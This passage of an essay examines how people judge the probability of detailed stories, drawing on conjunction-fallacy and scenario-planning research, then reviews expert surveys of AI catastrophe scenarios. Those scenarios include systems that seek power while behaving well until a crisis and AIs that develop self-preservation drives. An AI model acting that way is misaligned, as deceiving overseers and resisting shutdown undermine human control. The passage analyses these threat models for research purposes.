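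In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler brought several of these findings together. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total:

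P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s stands for support. Spelling out the ways A could happen, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, tends to increase A's support because it reminds people of possibilities or makes them more vivid.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader's support is 1 for "an AI disaster" and 9 for "no AI disaster". The reader then gives disaster a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a writer expands the first description to "an AI disaster through accident, misuse or sabotage" and its support rises to 1.6, the probability rises to 1.6/10.6, or about 15%, though the reader has learned nothing new about AI. If the writer instead lists ways for things to go well and the support for "no AI disaster" rises from 9 to 14, the probability of disaster falls to 1/15, or under 7%.

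In the Linda experiments, Tversky and Kahneman asked separate groups to rate statements about a woman named Linda from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely). "Linda is a bank teller" averaged 3.3. Adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" doesn't change the meaning, but that version averaged 3.9, so merely mentioning feminism made the statement seem more likely. The statement that she was both a bank teller and a feminist averaged 4.5.

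When people judge the parts of an event separately, the probabilities they give can add up to more than the probability they give the whole. Sometimes they even judge a single part to be more probable than the whole. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in *-ing* they would find in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with *n* in sixth place, which includes all the *-ing* words. Their median answer was 4.7, lower than the estimate for the *-ing* words, which are easier to think of.

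Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities will sum to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 100% and proposed a revised theory to account for them.

Support theory predicts that a list such as Critch and Tsimerman's five classes of AI catastrophe will make catastrophe seem more probable, and that *AI Survival Stories*, which lists ways to survive, will make it seem less probable. The theory does not predict which list will make a reader's estimate more accurate, since that depends on whether the reader had already allowed for the items on it.

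### What people hear in the word "probable"

Critics of the Linda experiments argued that participants were giving sensible answers to a different question. In ordinary English "probable" can mean credible or plausible, and so can the German *wahrscheinlich*. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) points out that if the question is purely mathematical, the description of Linda is irrelevant, because the answer follows from the word "and". But people normally assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason, so they look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant, such as plausibility.

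Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know the word. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. When the students chose from a list of meanings, they most often picked possibility, conceivability, plausibility and reasonableness.

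In a second experiment, some students first rated how good an example of each category Linda was, so they had already used the description before they were asked about probability. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud. In a third experiment, 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and none broke the rule.

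Tversky and Kahneman had already found that people make fewer errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. When the question asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When it asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made that error. Tversky and Kahneman thought counting made it easier to see that one group contains the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the change in wording helped because "how many" has only one meaning.

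Misunderstanding cannot explain all the results. In one experiment, students chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was the same as another with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one also appeared. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer one, which had a more typical mix of colours. The task did not use the word "probability". The forecasters in Istanbul answered in percentages, which also suggests that they were judging probability, although Hertwig and Gigerenzer could reply that a person can express a feeling of plausibility as a percentage.

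The dispute about the cause hardly matters to anyone who wants to use such judgments as forecasts. If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, people reason well enough but report plausibility when asked for probability. A survey that asks how probable an AI catastrophe is would then collect plausibility ratings expressed as percentages. A simple remedy would be to ask how many of 100 such cases would turn out a certain way, which is easy to ask about women like Linda but much harder to ask about an event that can happen only once.

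### An experiment by two opponents

Hertwig and Kahneman later designed a set of experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. They reported the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Participants estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description, which was either the single category or the combination. Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" covers both groups. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to rule this out. He predicted that the conjunction effect would then disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

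The table gives the average estimates. The last row comes from a 2021 replication. "Other categories" are groups, such as teachers, that participants also had to estimate.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | Combination with "and" | Combination with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, one other category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, no other categories | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, five other categories, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
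| 2021, no other categories | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in two of the 2001 experiments and Hertwig's in the one without other categories, which neither man had expected. Kahneman suggested that people read a description more analytically when they see it alone, and compare stereotypes when they have several to consider. Hertwig noted that adding five categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the one for the "and are" combination, so an experimenter could produce or remove the effect by choosing what else to ask. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor, and Kahneman conceded that people did not always rely on representativeness.

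In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the version without other categories on 1,032 people, having published their hypotheses and methods in advance. People's estimates for the combination were about twice as high as for bank tellers alone, with either wording. The surprising result of 2001 did not recur, which counts against Hertwig's explanation and leaves less for Kahneman's to explain.

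The same participants also read about James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists, and estimated how many of 100 such men were Republicans, or both Republicans and artists. The conjunction effect did not appear. The average estimate was higher for Republicans (18.4) than for Republicans who were also artists (15.2), as the conjunction rule requires. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the description of James was too weak. Participants thought that 58 of 100 women like Linda would be feminists, but that only 36 of 100 men like James would be artists.

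So the effect occurs even when people count cases and the wording is clear, but adding a detail doesn't reliably produce it. The detail has to fit the rest of the description very well, as feminism fits Linda. People who revise a failure story until nobody can find an unrealistic step are selecting for such details.

### Thirty rounds with a die

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) make a more radical objection in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*. They argue that the conjunction rule suits games of chance, where everyone has the same information and nobody learns anything from the result. In ordinary life, they say, people expect to learn from what happens, so they judge how likely an outcome is by how little it would surprise them. Hearing that Linda works in a bank would make people revise their picture of her, but they would revise it less if they also heard that she is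 still a feminist.

Adding events to a sequence can make it less surprising even though it makes it less probable, so surprise does not obey the conjunction rule. With a fair coin, four heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 16, and four heads followed by two tails have a probability of 1 in 64. The longer sequence is less surprising because it looks less like the work of a biased coin.

In the first Maynooth experiment, one version of the Linda problem presented her as a record that a computer filter had picked at random from a social media database. Among 191 computer science students, 64% chose the combination in the ordinary version and 39% in the database version. In the second experiment, 157 students bet on pairs of rolls of a simulated die with four green faces and two red ones. They could bet that the second roll would be red, which happens a third of the time, or that the first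 would be green and the second red, which happens two-ninths of the time. The share who chose the worse bet fell from 61% on the first round to 29% after 30 rounds.

The experiments show that people learn to avoid the error when they get quick, repeated feedback. The conjunction rule still applies to ordinary uncertainty, since it covers any probability, including one person's degree of belief about a single stranger. Maguire and colleagues concede that a bet on a combination never pays out as often as a bet on one of its parts. They describe a measure of surprise, which people may have good reasons to care about but which is not a forecast. Nordmann's definition of a plausible future, as one whose arrival would not greatly surprise people, describes much the same quantity.

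Feedback helped the students, who saw the result of each bet within seconds and then tried again. People who judge stories about AI catastrophe, such as a takeover, get no result to learn from, so they are in the same position as the students in the first round.

### Remembering what seemed likely

Hindsight bias leads people to misremember how probable an outcome seemed before they knew it. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various results. Some time after the visits, they unexpectedly asked the same people to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The remembered probabilities were generally higher than the original ones for events that people believed had happened. They were lower for events that people believed had not happened, though this effect was weaker.

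In related experiments, Fischhoff had people read about an unfamiliar historical conflict and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People tended to think the ending they were told had been more likely all along, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

Hindsight bias would distort any test of plausibility judgments collected after the outcomes were known. In the invented example, judges called 8 of 10 true stories and 36 of 90 false ones plausible, for a likelihood ratio of 2. If they rated the stories again after learning which had come true, they might call 9 of the true ones and only 30 of the false ones plausible. The ratio would rise to 2.7 even though their foresight had not improved. A test can therefore use only judgments recorded beforehand. People who say after an accident with an AI system that the danger had always been obvious may be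 showing the same bias.

### Inconsistent does not mean inaccurate

All the conjunction experiments compare judgments with one another. The two answers about Linda could not both be right, whatever she did for a living. This makes the experiments convincing, but it also means they provide little evidence of how far either answer is from the truth. The Istanbul figures show only that a person who held both views would have to raise the 0.14%, lower the 0.47%, or do both.

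The Soviet Union did not invade Poland in 1983 or break off relations with the United States, so the Istanbul forecasts can now be scored. Both groups had given these events less than a 1% chance, so both did well. An estimate of 0.47% for something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of about 0.00002, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance to the invasion and the break together, and 90% to the break, would have obeyed the conjunction rule and scored 0.64 and 0.81. Two rare events that did not occur are weak evidence of anyone's skill, but the example shows that judgments can obey the conjunction rule and still be much less accurate than ones that violate it.

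The experiments also don't show how often people make such errors outside the laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman said they had built their problems to produce conjunction errors, so the rates of 85% or 90% are not estimates of how common the errors are in everyday life. They suspected that a broader error was more common, in which people overestimate whatever is representative or easy to recall without contradicting themselves. Experiments designed to detect contradictions cannot detect that error. To find out whether people make it about new technology, and how large it is, researchers would have to collect probabilities for many developments in advance and then see which ones happen.

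## Plausibility in scenario planning, and trials of whether scenarios improve judgment

Scenario planners write detailed stories about several different futures so that an organisation can test its plans against each one. They require only that each story be plausible, and many decline to say how probable it is. Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenario planning in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell followed in the late 1960s. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used it.

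### How Shell used scenarios

The American strategist Herman Kahn used "scenario" to mean a hypothetical sequence of events leading from the present to some future. Most AI failure stories are scenarios in this sense. Millett recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2009) that in the early 1970s Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Shell changed the meaning to alternative end states, whatever steps might lead to them.

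Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, describe the version that is now standard in many fields:

1. Choose the issue to plan for.
2. List the forces that could affect it.
3. Link these forces in diagrams of cause and effect, each ending in one outcome, such as the number of deaths in a pandemic.
4. For each diagram, describe the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible.
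5. Pick the two diagrams whose outcomes are most uncertain and matter most.
6. Combine their extreme outcomes to get four possible futures.
7. Note the main features of each future.
8. Write each one up as a story that explains how it came about.

Shell's French subsidiary produced a simple set of this kind in 1970. Its four futures combined whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce with whether the French government would keep or relax the rules that favoured national oil companies. Wack, who worked on the exercise, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that it led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. The planners had listed uncertainties without working out what they could know.

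Wack's team therefore began to separate uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone can predict extraordinary effects at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares about five days later. The team looked for similar certainties in the oil market by comparing each exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend the income. No country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia had the oil to meet rising demand but would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave the oil in the ground.

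In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supplies were disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement with the exporters was due for renegotiation, and the three scenarios differed in how the world responded. In the B family, there was enough oil. The planners wrote the B scenarios to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect business as usual. One of them, the "three miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters willing to drain their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity.

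The managers were impressed, but Wack later found that at most a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios. In 1973 the team dropped the B family and made the disruption its basic assumption. That October, Arab exporters imposed an oil embargo, which convinced the remaining doubters.

### Why many planners refuse to give probabilities

Wilson's team at General Electric gave its scenarios intuitive probabilities, while Wack's team gave none. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts fail when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, five prominent forecasters had a median forecast of 2.1% growth for the American economy in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

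Another objection is that probabilities require a complete list of what could happen. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues argue that such a list is possible only in a closed system, such as a game of dice, and that companies have to plan for a world where things keep happening that nobody had thought to list.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because someone who gives a story a 10% chance has to leave 90% for everything else but doesn't have to know what everything else contains. Derbyshire and his co-authors reply in their 2025 article that people can still be surprised by what turns up in a category called "other". That is a good reason to keep looking for new scenarios, but it doesn't make the 10% estimate invalid.

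Shell's planners also sometimes used probabilities. Wack called the A family the most likely outcome. He dismissed the three miracles by citing an estimate from Shell's exploration staff that each oil region had a 30% chance of yielding the reserves needed, with only a very small chance that all of them would. If there were four regions with independent chances, the chain rule would put the probability of all four succeeding at 0.3⁴, or less than 1%, even though each step in the story seemed quite possible on its own.

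The best defence of leaving probabilities out is that scenario planning has a purpose other than prediction. The Harvard Business Review (2013) wrote that Shell's kind of scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". Wack wanted to change how managers saw the world, and a scenario can do this without coming true. But a planner who judges scenarios by whether managers found them useful doesn't learn whether the plausible ones tend to happen.

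### What planners mean by "plausible"

Urueña points out in *Understanding “plausibility”* (2019) that planners agree a scenario must be plausible but disagree on what that means. Van der Helm wants futurists to distinguish between "possible", "plausible" and "probable" because he or she regards vocabulary as their main tool. Ramírez and Selin trace the history of the words in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) and question whether planners have to choose between plausibility and probability.

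Researchers also disagree about where to look for plausibility. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence that it could occur. They propose a set of indications to check and try them out on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, instead studies the people who read scenarios and explains how their assessments of a scenario vary with the method used to construct it. If the same future can seem more or less plausible depending on how someone presents it, then calling it plausible is partly a judgment of the presentation.

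For a questionnaire, Derbyshire and colleagues took four signs of plausibility from earlier research:

- The outcome fits what the reader already knows.
- The causes leading to it are coherent.
- It follows from an understandable and compelling story.
- Nothing might block or prevent it.

Their signs of probability differed and included strong evidence that the outcome will happen and many past cases of it. A good writer can supply coherent causes and a compelling story for almost any future. Fit with what readers know is harder to fake, but it causes a different problem.

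People who judge a story by what they know will favour futures that resemble the past. Derbyshire and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which participants in scenario exercises judged plausibility by "what has gone on before". At stage 4, when planners discard outcomes that are too extreme to be plausible, they would then discard the shocks that the method is meant to prepare people for. The Joint Chiefs' planners may have done this when they rejected the exercise with a hijacked airliner. Stories about AI systems far more capable than today's also have no close precedent, so readers may find them implausible only because they are new.

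To test whether the word "plausible" leads people to consider a wider range of outcomes, Derbyshire and colleagues recruited 264 native English speakers with university degrees through a website. Each participant saw diagrams of what drives COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, and recent figures of 2,989 deaths a month and £264,244. They then gave a high and a low value for a date several months to a year ahead. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" values and a third "surprising" values. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

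| Word in the question | House price | Monthly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £76,000 | 5,100 |
| Plausible | £91,000 | 7,400 |
| Surprising | £193,000 | 25,000 |

"Plausible" produced only slightly wider ranges than "probable". The difference was barely statistically significant for house prices and not significant for deaths. "Surprising" produced much wider ranges for both, although the figure for deaths depends heavily on a few enormous answers.

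On the questionnaire, however, participants who had been asked for plausible values did distinguish a compelling story with nothing in its way from a likely event, but they gave much the same numbers anyway. In Hertwig and Gigerenzer's experiments, students who heard "probable" often took it to mean "plausible". Here participants seem to have done the reverse, answering as if "plausible" meant "probable", so a planner who asks only for plausible futures may get probable ones.

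Wider ranges are useful only if people's usual ranges are too narrow, which they generally are. One of the main claims made for scenarios is that they correct this.

### Trials with students

Few researchers have tested whether scenarios improve judgment. Derbyshire and his co-authors count 23 ways of constructing scenarios, few of which have been tested for effectiveness. They attribute the lack of testing to a belief that laboratories cannot reproduce the complexity of a real company. One study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and made higher profits, but this may be because successful companies are more likely to have planning departments.

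The early experiments had conflicting results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked business students to forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin and to give a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests that they became less confident. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology students for long-range forecasts of quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who read at least one scenario were more confident than those who read none. Phadnis and colleagues note that only the 1996 experiment had a control group, and that Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting.

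Schoemaker thought that scenarios work through the conjunction fallacy. In his view, detailed stories make extreme outcomes seem more likely than they are, which partly offsets people's earlier neglect of those outcomes and leads them to widen their ranges. But Derbyshire and colleagues failed to reproduce Schoemaker's results in a similar experiment, and they count the study by Phadnis and colleagues as further evidence against this explanation.

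None of this shows whether scenarios make forecasts more accurate. Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol tested that in 1987 by giving people past sales figures and giving some of them an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario as well. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (2013), by Önkal, Sayım and Gönül, also found higher confidence among people who gave a range instead of a single number.

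In a later experiment, scenarios made forecasts worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students charts of weekly demand for six phones and tablets. The researchers generated the demand by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Some students saw only the charts, while others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario, in either a mild or a strong version.

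| Forecaster | Average error, in units |
|---|---|
| Students with charts only | 16.9 |
| Students with mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Students with strong scenarios | 23.4 |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 |

The students who read scenarios made errors about 40% larger than those who did not. Goodwin and colleagues think those who read them believed whichever scenario agreed with the most recent week's sales, so the two opposing scenarios did not cancel out. If sales had just risen, for example, students would have taken the optimistic scenario as the explanation and discounted the pessimistic one.

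The scenarios did not correct overconfidence either. Students also stated how sure they were that sales would fall within 5% of their forecast. Their answers implied that demand typically varied by 5 or 6 units from week to week, whether or not the students had read scenarios. The true figure was 12.5 for half the products and 25 for the others.

Because demand was random, the scenarios in this experiment contained no useful information and could only distract readers. A scenario describing a real danger that readers had overlooked might improve their forecasts. Still, the experiment shows that a believable story can make forecasts less accurate even when a reader has good data and an equally believable opposing story.

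### Trials with experts

Phadnis and colleagues studied executives, planners and other specialists in three one-day workshops at American transport agencies. The experts assessed investments in roads, railways and ports that would serve the next 30 years. The researchers assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, partly at random. The experts gave their opinions before reading their scenario, after discussing it with others who had the same one, and after hearing about all the scenarios.

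At a seaport, 69.5% of the judgments changed between the first round and the last. Average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%, because some experts became more confident and others less. Overall confidence did not change at a state transport department either. This lack of overall change fits neither Schoemaker's finding nor Kuhn and Sniezek's.

Experts' opinions also shifted towards the scenario they happened to get. Among the judgments at the seaport that changed after a single scenario, 47% became more favourable to the investment in question. The figure was 63% for investments that were useful in the expert's scenario and 31% for wasteful ones. After a morning discussing one scenario, the experts gave advice about the next 30 years that leaned towards it, though nobody had told them it was more likely than the others.

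The size of this effect is uncertain because the experts in each group voted on which investments were useful in their scenario. Someone who came to favor a new railway might both vote for it and recommend it, which would produce some of the match. Experts who had been certain at the start changed 37% of their judgments, compared with 71% overall.

In the third workshop, at a federal agency, experts chose between committing money to specific projects and investing more flexibly. The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65% to 50% after the experts had considered several scenarios. Planners hope for this change because flexible plans suit an uncertain future. But the workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. It is also too early to tell whether the experts' advice improved, because the investments have decades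 to run.

### When the probabilities add up to more than 100%

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how scenarios affect experts' probability estimates. Specialists considered possible futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might or might not secede, and worked through the ways each future could come about. This led them to raise their probabilities for one future after another, which is the unpacking effect described earlier. The futures were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to no more than 1, but the totals rose above 1.

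The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, were the most affected. They had been the better forecasters in his main study, but their willingness to take other views seriously seems to have worked against them here, because they could find something believable in every story.

Suppose an expert gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three futures, exactly one of which will happen. After reading a persuasive story about each, the expert raises every probability by 20 points, so that they total 160%. The expert's Brier score, averaged over the three futures, gets worse by 0.04 whichever one happens. If the first happens, the score goes from 0.127 to 0.167.

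The expert can make the probabilities add up to 100% by dividing each by 1.6, which gives 44%, 31% and 25%. But the stories have still moved them closer together, and the expert has learned nothing about which future is coming. Most people who read a single AI failure story don't make even this correction, because they don't write down probabilities for the alternatives.

### Shell's scenarios compared with events

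Shell's first company-wide set of four scenarios, from the early 1970s, is old enough to check against what happened. Wack wrote that the scenarios covered a wide span of possible futures and that each was internally consistent. The boldest assumed that the exporting governments would triple their income from each barrel of oil after the 1975 renegotiation. None of the four had that income rising above $5 a barrel by 1985, in 1970 dollars. By January 1974, about three years after the scenarios were written, the Gulf exporters were taking about $7 a barrel, or nearly $6 in 1970 dollars, which was more than any of the four had allowed for.

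The 1972 set did better. The disruption in the A family happened, but about two years early, and it began with a wartime embargo instead of a renegotiation. A strict scorer could call that a miss, but a company that had prepared for the scenario would still have benefited. The three miracles did not occur. The planners had called another B scenario, which assumed ten years of low economic growth, implausible because they thought governments would never accept the unemployment. Growth in the industrialised countries did slow over the next decade and unemployment did rise, but partly because oil had become expensive, whereas in the scenario slow growth kept oil plentiful.

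The planners were right about which family of scenarios was more plausible. But this is one judgment about one outcome, described by the man who led the work. The case is also famous because it succeeded, and companies whose scenarios missed the oil crisis had less reason to publish them. A proper test would collect many sets of scenarios before the outcomes were known and count how often events fell inside their range. Events should fall inside a 90% range nine times in ten, but planners have not said how often they should fall inside a plausible range, so even then it would be unclear what score would count as passing.

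### Reading a planning scenario as a forecast

A reader who takes a planning scenario for a forecast will often be misled, even if the planner did the job well, because planners choose extreme outcomes on purpose at stage 4. Suppose there are two independent uncertainties, each with two extremes, and each extreme has a 10% chance of being reached or passed. Each of the four stories then has a probability of 1%, and there is a 96% chance that none of them happens. The stories show the limits of what the organisation should prepare for, and most of the probability lies between them.

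Some scenarios describe futures their authors don't expect. In 1973 Shell's planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil disruption came 5 years late in one and 15 years late in the other. The planners considered both to be illusions, and used them to work out how much Shell would regret preparing too early. An outsider can't tell from reading a well-written phantom scenario that its author disbelieves it.

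Giving each of four scenarios a 25% chance is also unjustified, because the number of scenarios depends on the planning method rather than on the world. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, warns against putting unjustified numbers on uncertainty and against overlooking possibilities missing from the set. Both mistakes are easy to make with AI failure stories, which usually reach the public one at a time.

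How readers should judge a story therefore depends on whether its author meant to predict anything. *AI 2027* is partly a forecast, so readers can fairly judge it by whether its dates prove right. If a story was written only to test plans, readers have to estimate its probability themselves. They will do this better if they write down a probability before reading, compare the story with several alternatives, including "none of these", and make the probabilities add up to 100%.

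## Which AI failure stories experts and the public find plausible

In August 2020 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked researchers to divide 100% among five AI failure stories and an "other" category. They sent the survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then estimate how likely each story was to be the explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the results, describes the five stories:

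- Superintelligence: AI moves quickly from human level to far above it, and one or a few systems act on goals that nobody has tested.
- Influence-seeking: the second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which systems that want power behave well until a crisis.
- Measurable goals: the first part of the same essay, in which the measurements improve while the things people care about get worse.
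- War: AI leads countries to fight one another, perhaps because one of them gains a military advantage.
- Misuse: terrorists, dictators or billionaires use AI to destroy the world or to dominate it permanently.

The median estimate for each story was between 10% and 12.5%, so none stood out, and "other" got 20%. Astral Codex Ten had expected war and misuse to get the highest estimates, since both could happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

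The medians were similar, but many respondents had strong opinions. At least one story got 5% or less from 77% of respondents, and about half gave 5% or less to at least two. Yet each story also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. On average, individual estimates differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the story. That difference would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer.

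### What the disagreement implies

When forecasters disagree this much, most of them cannot be very accurate, whatever happens. For any event:

average Brier score of the individuals = Brier score of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their mean. The mean forecasts were about 15% for each of the five stories and 25% for "other". If one of the five came true, the mean forecast would score 0.146 across the six options. The variance adds at least 0.008, so respondents would score 0.154 or worse on average. Someone who knew nothing about AI and gave each option one chance in six would score 0.139. The respondents could beat that person on average only if the catastrophe turned out to be "other".

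A few respondents may still be excellent judges, but the survey can't show which ones. As a group, respondents also seem to have recognized their limits, since their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the question was framed. Carlier and his co-authors defined an AI catastrophe as one that people could have avoided by handling AI differently. Read literally, this definition includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. The stories also overlapped, so two people who expected the same events could have assigned them to different stories.

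Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind for "other", and most of these had no public write-up. A reader who judges the danger by published accounts could find a flaw in all five stories and still not address the category that these researchers thought most likely.

Respondents also leaned slightly towards stories from their own field. People in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, and technical researchers worried more about systems with the wrong goals. Astral Codex Ten gives the difference as roughly 10% versus 15%. The transport experts in the scenario workshops leaned towards whichever future they had spent the morning discussing, and years of work on one kind of failure might have a similar effect. But people may choose a field because they think its dangers are the most serious.

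Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence story. They may have heard good objections to it, but the estimates also have to add up to 100%, so adding a new story lowers the estimates for older ones even if nobody finds a flaw in them. Christiano's two stories, for example, had appeared only in 2019. A researcher might have given superintelligence 60% only because there were few other stories, then moved to 20% as more appeared.

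### A larger panel

Discussion doesn't seem to remove the disagreement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their answers. When they finally chose their three greatest concerns from a list of 24 risks, the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%.

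The experts also estimated the probability that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by September 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. They gave one estimate assuming nobody takes new precautions and another assuming cost-effective ones. They rated only risks they knew about.

| Risk | No new precautions | Cost-effective precautions |
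|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI with goals that conflict with human ones | 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 17% | 7% |

These estimates are easier to test than those from 2020 because they have a deadline. The panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of reaching catastrophic scale within five years if no new precautions are taken, and the other six at least a 5% chance. On those estimates, an average of at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1 risks should reach that scale, whether or not the risks are connected. One disaster could count under several headings, and Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures do not give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks tend to occur together, five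 years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the panel overestimated them.

The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is. Saeri and colleagues found less disagreement about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime, than about misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power. One would expect this if experts rely on base rates where they have them and on a story's plausibility where they don't.

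The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, many of whom had volunteered. Researchers in the wider field describe different worries. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed concerns that nearly 4,000 AI researchers described in their own words, and found that most were concerned about everyday problems with how people use AI, not an apocalypse. It is therefore hard to interpret a claim that "experts" find a story plausible without knowing which experts were asked.

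### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers. The 111 who took part said how much they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew various technical terms.

The answers formed two clusters. People in the first expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, and tended to think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated and that humans could always switch off a misbehaving AI. People in the second expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

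If Field is right, experts judge a failure story largely by their general picture of AI. An expert who rejects one takeover story will probably reject the next, whatever its details. A hundred expert verdicts on a story may therefore contain little more information than two, one from each camp.

The two camps also differed in which AI safety terms they knew. Of the participants, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same things, such as their own survival. Participants who knew the term better tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in their answers). Familiarity with "scalable oversight", ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, was linked to a larger difference. Among participants who knew that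 term, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But worrying about AI could also lead people to read about it and learn the vocabulary, and knowing the vocabulary doesn't make them right. The most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

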